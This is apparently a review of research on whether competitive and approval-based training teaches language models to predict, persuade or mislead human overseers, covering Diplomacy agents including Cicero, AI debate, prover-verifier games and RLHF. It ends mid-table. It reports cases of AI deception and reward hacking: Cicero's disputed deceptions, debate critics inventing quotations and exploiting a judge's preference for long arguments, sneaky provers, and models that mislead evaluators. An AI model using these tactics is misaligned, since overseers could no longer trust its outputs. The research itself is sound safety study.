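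In the seven-player version, the researchers placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot combines what it learned from human games with a search for better moves.

| Single player | Other six players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
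| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

A single copy of DORA, a program trained by self-play, scored less than an equal share in games with SearchBots, and a single SearchBot scored far lower in games with copies of DORA. Each program was at a disadvantage among players with different conventions. DORA agents from two training runs that differed only in their random starting point couldn't work together either, so self-play had taught DORA to fit in with one particular population.

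Starting from human games helped a lot against SearchBot, but the researchers got their best results when they never updated the human-trained network that proposed moves during self-play and stopped training early.

### Keeping predictions close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) found that self-play agents were also poor at predicting people. DORA correctly predicted 29.1% of the orders that human players gave their units, and the agent that started from human games predicted 37.8%.

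Their own method, piKL, assumes that each player wants a good result but tends to play as people usually do. Let τ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* according to a model trained to imitate human games, and let *Q*(*a*) be the action's average value given what the other players are likely to do. The predicted policy π maximizes average value minus λ times its divergence from τ, which gives

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

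This is the RLHF formula with human play as the reference policy and λ in place of β.

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the first is worth 0 and the second 1. With λ at 1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × *e*, or about 0.27, so the second action gets a probability of 23%. With λ at 0.1, the second action's weight is 0.1 × *e*¹⁰, or about 2,203, which gives it a probability of over 99.9%. piKL therefore predicts that players will stick closer to people's usual choices when λ is large and favor the highest-value action when λ is small. Since each action's value depends on what everyone else does, piKL repeatedly updates each player's policy against its current predictions of the others, then averages the policies over the rounds.

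With λ at 0.1, the method predicted human orders in Diplomacy about as accurately as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as pure imitation against six copies of the imitation model. In chess, a related method that searches ahead from the imitation model raised accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated about 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. For players rated about 1100, the best gain was 0.2 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so modeling their planning helps more.

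Learning the value of actions can therefore help a program predict skilled people, though it helped only a little in these tests. The same might hold for overseers. A model that is good at checking proofs could better predict which errors an expert evaluator would catch. But it wouldn't need competition to learn proof checking, and the skill would be less useful for predicting a tired evaluator who skips the proof.

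In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this kind of prediction throughout self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, models players as having different values of λ, where a higher λ means following human habits more closely. It predicts fairly human play from others but chooses its own move with a low λ, which lets it depart further from those habits.

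The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament with 62 people, along with DORA and BRBot. BRBot had trained to play the best response to a fixed model that imitated human players. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The ranks are based on Elo ratings and include only the 43 participants who played at least five games.

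| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of three or four points, so the tournament doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best people. DORA's score is much further from the others. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

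Diplodocus also beat BRBot in games among programs, scoring 28% to 29% against a mixed population compared with BRBot's 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues think this is partly because a program that trains only against the imitation model learns to exploit blunders that the model makes but people rarely do. A language model trained against simulated users or a frozen reward model could have the same problem.

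### How Cicero planned and talked

In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to reach human-level performance in the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes a system that kept planning largely separate from writing messages.

1. An imitation model read the board and Cicero's conversation with a player, then estimated what orders each of them would give.
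2. A version of piKL shifted these predictions toward orders that would benefit the player. It used only the conversation which that player had seen, so Cicero didn't assume that the target of a secret attack knew about it.
3. Cicero chose the orders with the highest expected value against its predictions, with a small penalty for orders that didn't fit what it had said.
4. It formed an "intent", made up of its own planned orders and the orders it wanted its partner to give. It considered only orders that the partner might plausibly give, and picked those that were best for Cicero.
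5. A language model wrote possible messages to match the intent.
6. Filters removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the intent, and messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's plan.

Cicero repeated this whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it submitted its latest orders. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and began to pull back. When England instead replied angrily, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90% and kept its defenses in place. This kind of opponent modeling could matter for overseers because the prediction changes with what a person writes.

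The developers used human data at nearly every stage. They had records of 125,261 online games, including about 12.9 million messages. They trained the imitation model on these games and used human play as the anchor during self-play. The 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned first from internet text and then by imitating players' messages. To teach it to follow intents, the developers labeled each message with the orders it seemed to imply.

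Cicero learned through self-play what positions were worth and which moves were strong. The self-play had no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much compute, so the language model was never rewarded for winning an argument or a game. We therefore can't tell from Cicero whether competitive training makes a language model more persuasive to people, although people often cite it as an AI system that learned to manipulate them through play.

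Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

### Was it strategy or persuasion?

These results don't show how much Cicero gained by talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent Cicero's own messages, only information about moves, or random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centers over random messages, and the true effect could have been zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

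Copies of Cicero can already predict one another fairly well, so negotiation may be more useful with people. The researchers therefore also ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. To measure persuasion, the researchers had the people enter their planned moves before each round of negotiation, and compared Cicero's logged intents in the same way. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient adopted a move that hadn't been in their plan.

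People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero was good at knowing what moves to make but struggled to be convincing. Cicero could beat people at the game while persuading them about half as often as other people did, and persuasion is the skill that matters more in conversation with an overseer.

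The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cicero, because these players knew they might be talking to a program and became good at spotting it. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet the researchers' software flagged broken commitments in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. Only about half of the flagged cases were genuine, so these rates are rough. Cicero may have been unpersuasive partly because people distrusted it, and an assistant that people trust could be more persuasive with the same messages.

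Human players also reported lying more often to Cicero (in about 5% of their messages) than to each other (2%). A program that learns about people from games like these is trained on behavior that is less honest than usual, so it may be poor at predicting how people behave when they ask for help or rate an answer.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anybody invaded the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the plan with Germany before promising to defend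 England.

Meta's team had already written on Reddit, under the account name MetaAI_Official, that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". The essay *we need to talk about cicero* calls this the "strategic flexibility" framing. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines deception by what a system causes other players to believe, and by that definition Cicero was deceptive even though its developers had designed it to be honest.

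The two sides disagree partly about what the word means and partly about what happened. Cicero replanned after every message, so its plan when it wrote to England may have differed from the one it had discussed with Germany. The sequence of messages makes this seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A log of Cicero's intent when it wrote to England would be better evidence.

The filter in step 6 is more relevant to overseers than whether Cicero lied. For this filter, Cicero predicted how the other players would act after reading each possible message, and held back messages that would hurt its plan, such as one that revealed a coming attack. This could leave people with a false belief without Cicero writing anything false, much like the partial lies that the Werewolves model told as an assistant. But the developers built the filter deliberately, so Cicero didn't learn this kind of concealment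 from competition.

Another of Cicero's falsehoods probably had little to do with strategy. After Cicero was offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner dealt only with orders on the board, so the excuse most likely came from the language model's imitation of human players. A language model can learn lies that work on people by imitating how people write.

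### Cooperation in Overcooked and surprises in Go

The video game Overcooked is a simpler example of how competition can hide a poor model of people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. The researchers point out that in a zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can't hurt a player who has prepared for the worst, and may help. In their example, a program's predicted score is 3, but it gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In a cooperative example, the program could earn the predicted 8 only with its partner's help, and when the partner does something else, both get 1.

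In Overcooked, self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of human play that they hadn't trained with. Agents that had trained with a different human model usually did better, even though that model had learned from only part of the roughly 16 recorded games per kitchen. The same pattern was weaker with real people. Carroll and colleagues attribute the gain to agents adapting to their partner's actions.

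Training with a range of programs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that ignored its partner's preference for tomato soup and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had all played only to maximize the score. In one kitchen in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on deliberately varied conventions did better with 25 human users than an expert human partner did. Variety can apparently make up for some missing human data, provided it covers the ways people differ.

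Self-play can leave a program with weaknesses even in a purely competitive game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched thousands of positions before each move. It won by building a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo misjudged. Strong human players have learned this strategy and beaten superhuman programs without a computer's help. After KataGo's developers trained it against the attack, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games against a version that hardly searched. With some further training, the attacker could beat the updated KataGo too.

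KataGo's extensive training did not prepare it for an opponent who played in an unfamiliar way. Similarly, an overseer who tests a model in a way that its training opponents never did may find a weakness that those opponents missed.

### Language models against people in 2026

Cicero and the other programs were each built for a single game. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues tested general-purpose language models in a game based on Risk, without training them on it. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each player has a secret pair of regions to conquer. Players can see only the territories they own or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation with an opponent, and as in Diplomacy, the deals are not binding. Players can also send troops to strengthen an opponent, which gives them something concrete to bargain with.

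Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, with three models as opponents in each game. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with language models in place of the human.

| Player in the human's seat | Games won |
|---|---|
| Person | 41.5% |
| Average of six models | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% |

In games with one person and three models, the models' average win rate was at most 19.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human win rate, but against other models, so its result doesn't show how well it would do against people.

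People bargained harder than the average model. They promised to send troops in about 6 of every 100 deals, while the models made 38 such promises per 100 deals. People also accepted 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the conference version of *Cooperate to Compete*, the best human players also kept their agreements significantly less often than the best model. These differences suggest that the models lost to people partly because they were too accommodating, which may come from their training as assistants.

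Changing the instructions was enough to reduce that tendency. When O'Neill and colleagues prompted models to deceive opponents if necessary, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, judging by the models' written reasoning. Their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Prompting them to bargain more aggressively instead raised it to 30.9%. The models could therefore already deceive other models well enough to win more often, without practicing the game first. The researchers tried these prompts only against other models, and a person might have been harder to fool.

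O'Neill and colleagues see training on such games as a natural next step, but doubt that self-play would teach a model to handle or manipulate opponents with different goals and weaknesses. The Diplomacy results support this doubt for programs that start without human data, but language models start with it.

### What human data supplied

In Diplomacy, agents learned from human data which conventions people follow, how often they fail to act in their own interests, and what language they use to make deals. DORA could not have learned any of this by playing against copies of itself. The equivalent for modeling human overseers might be knowing which claims they usually check or how they interpret a confident tone, which a model can't work out from the rules of Werewolves.

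Unlike DORA, a language model already has much of this knowledge from pretraining when it begins competitive training. But a program can lose such knowledge. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent first on human games and then by ordinary self-play, and its predictions of human moves got worse as self-play went on. Diplodocus-High kept predicting people well while its play improved, because the human anchor stayed fixed.

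The similar penalty in RLHF may protect a language model's knowledge of people less well than the penalty in Diplomacy does. In Diplomacy, the agent and its human opponents choose from the same kinds of orders, so one imitation model can restrain the agent and predict the other players. In conversation, the penalty applies to the model's own answers, and nothing directly trains it to keep predicting what the user will write or how an evaluator will judge. Competitive training could therefore make a language model better at winning but worse at predicting people. To detect this, researchers would have to test the model's predictions of people before and after training, as the Diplodocus team did with its records of human games.

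## Debate training and the move from model judges to human judges

The people in the Diplomacy experiments were opponents or allies, but an overseer is more like the judge of a debate. In AI debate, two language models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems this way. They hoped a person could judge a debate about a question too hard to answer alone, because each system would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

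Debate comes closer than other competitive training to testing transfer to overseers. As in a two-player game, one debater's reward rises as the other's falls, but a judge decides both rewards, so each debater benefits from predicting what the judge will believe. Researchers can also train debaters with a model as the judge and then replace it with people, which would show whether arguments that persuade the model also persuade people.

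Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. In most versions, the judge can question the consultant before deciding whether to believe it. Ordinary RLHF resembles consultancy in that no opponent points out an answer's flaws to the evaluator.

### Choosing the arguments that persuade a model

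*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story word for word, so debaters couldn't pass off invented quotations as genuine.

In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, the debating model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most persuasive. The researchers did not train the debaters, so the results show how choosing arguments for persuasiveness affects a debate, but not what a model learns from debating. The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer.

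| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More selection made both consultants and debaters more persuasive, but it made the model judge less accurate with consultants and more accurate with debaters. Accuracy fell with consultants because selection helped them more when they were wrong. Debaters gained more from selection when they were defending the correct answer, presumably because the story contained better quotations to support it.

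The benefit of selection partly carried over to model judges that had played no role in it. Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same debates, and both were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. But these two judges and GPT-4-Turbo ranked some of the debaters differently. Accuracy was also lower when GPT-4-Base picked the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged them than when GPT-4-Turbo did both, so some of the benefit was specific to the judge.

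### Why the judge's accuracy isn't enough

A debater could become much more persuasive to people without changing human judges' accuracy, because when both debaters are copies of the same model, any persuasive skill that works equally well for true and false answers cancels out. The human judges' 88% accuracy therefore doesn't establish that debaters optimized against a model also persuade people, though it is often taken as evidence that they do.

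In a hypothetical example of the problem, people are right 75% of the time when they judge two untrained debaters. One debater then goes through training, and people judge its debates against the untrained version.

| Effect of training on people | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Accuracy with two trained debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Argues better for true answers only | 84% | 25% | 84% |
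| Persuades better on either side | 84% | 37% | 75% |
| Argues better for false answers only | 75% | 37% | 63% |

In the third row, training has made the debater clearly better at persuading people, including when it is wrong, yet accuracy is the same as in the first row. To measure whether persuasiveness transfers, researchers would need to have debaters of different strengths argue before human judges and record who wins.

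Khan and colleagues did part of this in a smaller experiment with 519 judgments, in which people judged two debaters that model judges had rated lower than the main one. The main debater, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 versions of each argument, had an Elo rating of 141, compared with 79 for Claude 2.1 with four versions and −60 for GPT-3.5 with 16. Both weaker models were less persuasive to people as consultants, and people judged their debates less accurately.

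So the researchers could learn something about people from the models' ratings. But the two weaker debaters got very similar results from people, even though their ratings were 139 points apart. With that gap, the higher-rated debater should win about 69% of their debates before a model judge. Claude 2.1 and the main debater were only 62 points apart, yet people responded to them quite differently. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

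The experiment also varied too many things at once. The three debaters were different models, GPT-4-Turbo was better than the others at many tasks besides persuasion, and people judged the weaker debaters on different questions. The right comparison would test a single model with and without selection on the same questions. The closest available comparison is among the pilot experiments, where people's accuracy in debates without questions from the judge was always between 86% and 92%, including in a pilot that used no selection. These results give no sign that selection made much difference to people's accuracy, though the pilots also varied in their questions, prompts and models.

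Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and the researchers read all 161 of these cases. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the important evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant would quote passages that seemed to support that answer and avoid the ones that didn't. The Werewolves model's partial lies about the zipper worked in the same way. In debates, the most common cause of mistakes was that the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly.

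### Training debaters against a model judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did change the debater's weights. They started with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and trained it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself on the same kind of story questions. At each turn it produced two speeches, and training favored the one that made the judge more confident in the debater's side.

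The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. This makes it closer to a human judge than an ordinary model is, but it still predicts what people would decide rather than recording their decisions. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against the other versions saved during training, compared with 31% for the version trained only by imitation. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing. The judge sided with them in about half of cases, up from 36%, but its accuracy did not improve.

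After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first.

Arnesen and colleagues then tested the models with an unfamiliar judge, GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Across the saved versions, the debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for consultants. Debaters seem to have learned ways of arguing that work on more than one judge, while some of what consultants learned worked mainly on the judge they had trained with.

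This is good evidence that competition can discourage judge-specific tricks. The correlation of 0.98 means that the versions that did better with one judge also did better with the other, but the improvement could still have been much smaller with GPT-4o. Both judges come from OpenAI and may well share weaknesses, and no humans judged the trained models.

It is also unclear how much the debaters learned about each other. When the judge read speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, which left no chance to reply, as after two-round debates. The debaters improved mainly by presenting more evidence to the judge and gained little from answering their opponent.

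*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about new questions. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and evolved the instructions given to debaters, discarding the worst-performing half in each generation. In some populations, debaters competed to persuade a model judge, while in others they worked in pairs to help it reach the correct answer. The gap between accuracy on familiar and on new questions was up to 13.94% smaller for the competitive instructions than for the cooperative ones. Because the judge was a language model, this is evidence of transfer to new questions but not to people. In one example run, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, until instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two.

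### When the critic learns to fool the judge

The largest experiment so far used stronger models and a task with checkable answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both a solver, which wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic, which argued that the solutions were wrong. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

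For comparison, the researchers trained a solver without a critic. It soon learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver remained accurate.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

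Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, which was under 5 points, so the improvement was about 2 points. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers would use debate on tasks where they can't check the answers, and they wouldn't know when to stop a training run that was getting worse.

These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's speeches. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this hacking here, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

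The critic still learned some bad habits within the limits. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution and put its claims in bold and capital letters. The weakened judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, but the solver then began using bold and capitals too.

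Critics behaved even worse in a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections to correct solutions. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution was right, then called it wrong in the last speech, when the solver could no longer respond. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A person might well notice the contradiction, so this trick could fail on people.

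In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single network played both solver and critic. Training made it a better and more honest solver, but also gave it practice at discrediting correct work. An assistant built from such a network might keep the solver's habits, the critic's, or both. No one has tested this by having the models talk with people.

In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic with two different rewards. When the reward depended on the critic's own verdict, the critic learned to recognize wrong solutions fairly well. When it depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, the critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely. Either way, being right gave the critic only a limited advantage with this judge.

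Tricks that work on a judge also seem to transfer easily from one question to another. When Kenton and colleagues cut the number of training problems to a fifth, models that learned from correct answers did much worse on new problems than on those they had trained on. Models that learned from the judge's approval showed a much smaller gap in reward. The researchers suggest that a judge makes the same mistakes whatever the question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. By the same reasoning, a trick should transfer less easily from one judge to another, because it exploits a particular judge's mistakes.

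### How people and model judges differ

How well a debater's trick works on people depends on whether they share the model judge's weaknesses. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) studied this using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark the replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight language models then played the poster and decided whether each reply would change their view.

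The models did little better than chance. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since half of the replies had succeeded, these scores mean the models matched the posters' decisions about 54% to 59% of the time.

The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people. A debater that does well with a second model judge may therefore be relying on something that models share but people lack. This weakens the evidence from GPT-4o in the study by Arnesen and colleagues, because that test can rule out tricks that work on only one model but not those that work on most models.

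Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. The critics had exploited length before Kenton and colleagues limited it, so that tactic might have some effect on people too, although longer replies on a forum may simply contain better arguments. Replies that brought in new material and sounded confident did better with people, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, but only about 1% of replies were of this kind.

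The models' low scores may not mean that they understand people badly. Chen and colleagues compared the models with the posters themselves, who knew their own views, and did not test how well other people could guess. A poster may also have been persuaded later in the conversation, which the data would count as a failure. When the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight erred mostly by expecting arguments to fail. This version is closer to predicting an evaluator's reaction, and a model that makes this mistake would underestimate how easily it could persuade an evaluator.

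A debate can also help people and mislead a model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote both sides of each debate, with three short speeches per side. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. The table shows how often people, and models assigned no prior beliefs, chose correctly.

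| Judge | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for people who read debates, for GPT-5.2 and for Gemma. People gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, because the models already answered most of the questions correctly. The group that read debates started 10 points below the group that spoke to a consultant and finished about 9 points above it, so some of its improvement may reflect its unusually low starting score. After reading the debates, Gemma did no better than chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly before.

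People's final accuracy was also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. The science debates had no underlying story and no tool to verify quotations, so the judges had less evidence they could check. Verified quotations are useful to any judge, and 81% of the judges in the earlier study who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. Good arguments may therefore transfer from model judges to people mainly when they rest on evidence that both can check.

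Model judges also differ from each other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability. Results with a poor model judge may be little help in predicting results with people, or even with a better model.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues shows how people respond to debates. Because they didn't train the debaters or vary their strength, it can't show whether practice with a model judge makes a debater more persuasive to people.

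### Simulated users

A model can also practice on simulated people, which are language models that play users, customers or voters. Developers use them because they are much cheaper than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. Both the simulators and the people had to get the same AI agent to do tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, then rate how it had gone.

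The simulated users were too easy to deal with. They gave all the relevant information at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and didn't complain when the agent made a mistake. They also rated the agent too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like people would find the agent by 55% of the rating scale, and their overall score by 18%. On an index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

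These differences matter most for the modeling that conversation requires. A model trained with simulated users would seldom need to notice that someone was confused or losing patience, because its users rarely were. As in the earlier experiments with artificial opponents, training can't reward a model for telling users apart when they all behave in much the same way.

However, some of what a model learns from a simulated audience does work on people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained small models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different backgrounds, who chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. The other also trained it to predict what each customer thought of both pitches, which directly taught it about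 its audience.

El and Zou then tested one of the trained models on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and one from the original, and asked which made them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. With simulated customers, the same model had won about 55.9% of comparisons. In this case, almost all of the advantage seems to have transferred to people.

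This is one of the few results in which people judged a model that had been trained to please an artificial audience. It shows that persuasiveness can transfer, but not why. The trained model misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its pitches, up from 2.3%. That increase is too small to explain most of the additional times people chose its pitches, so they probably preferred them for more ordinary reasons, such as better writing or a clearer explanation of what the product does.

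Learning to predict the audience doesn't seem to have been very important either. Against versions without this training, versions trained to predict the audience's thoughts averaged only 0.2 points above an even split in sales, 1.2 in elections and 1.6 on social media. These comparisons used simulated audiences. The test with human audiences included only a version with the extra training, so it can't show whether the training helped there.

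The competition in this experiment was also limited. The same model wrote both pitches, and it never saw or responded to a rival's work. El and Zou did not compare it with a model that had learned to write good product descriptions without competing, and such a model might have appealed to people just as much.

### Sound arguments and hidden mistakes

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tests exploitation more directly, using grade-school math problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training rewarded "helpful" provers for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and "sneaky" provers for incorrect solutions that it accepted. People then checked solutions from different stages of training under a time limit. They judged the helpful provers' solutions more accurately when those came from later in training,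 but judged the sneaky provers' later solutions less accurately.

Both sound argument and deception therefore carried over from a model to people, perhaps partly because of how the verifier was trained. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge fixed, so a simple trick could keep working throughout training. A verifier that keeps learning should stop accepting simple tricks, which leaves mistakes that anyone checking the mathematics quickly would struggle to spot. If so, training against an improving judge would remove the tricks least likely to work on people and keep the ones most likely to.

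The sneaky provers could have succeeded without knowing anything about people. A wrong step that looks right can fool a small model and a hurried person for the same reason, and a clear solution helps both. The experiment also rewarded deception directly, whereas debate rewards it only when it is the easier way to win. When the researchers trained a model only for correct answers, without a verifier, its solutions became harder for people to check. The verifier therefore seems to have made the helpful provers' solutions clearer, but this comparison can't show how much of the sneaky provers' success came from competition.

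The missing experiment for debate is fairly simple. Researchers could compare a debater trained against a model judge, the same model before training, and a third version trained for equally long on problems without an opponent. People would judge debates between them on new questions, with each version defending the correct answer half the time. If the trained debater won more often only when defending the correct answer, it would have learned to argue soundly. If it also won more often when defending the wrong answer, and the third version did not, practice against a model judge would have taught it something that exploits people.

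## Experiments on training against human approval

A model can learn to exploit its evaluators without facing an opponent. Since 2024, researchers have trained single models to win the approval of people, simulated users and other models, with no reward for beating a rival. These experiments show how much exploitation to expect from training without competition.

### Misleading people under time pressure

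*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to get people to accept wrong answers. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a set of about 34.

Wen and colleagues used three rewards. For the passages, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, any program that passed the two easiest tests received the reward. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the rule's verdicts and the evaluators' was 0.59, almost as high as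 the 0.63 between evaluators.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
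|---|---|---|---|
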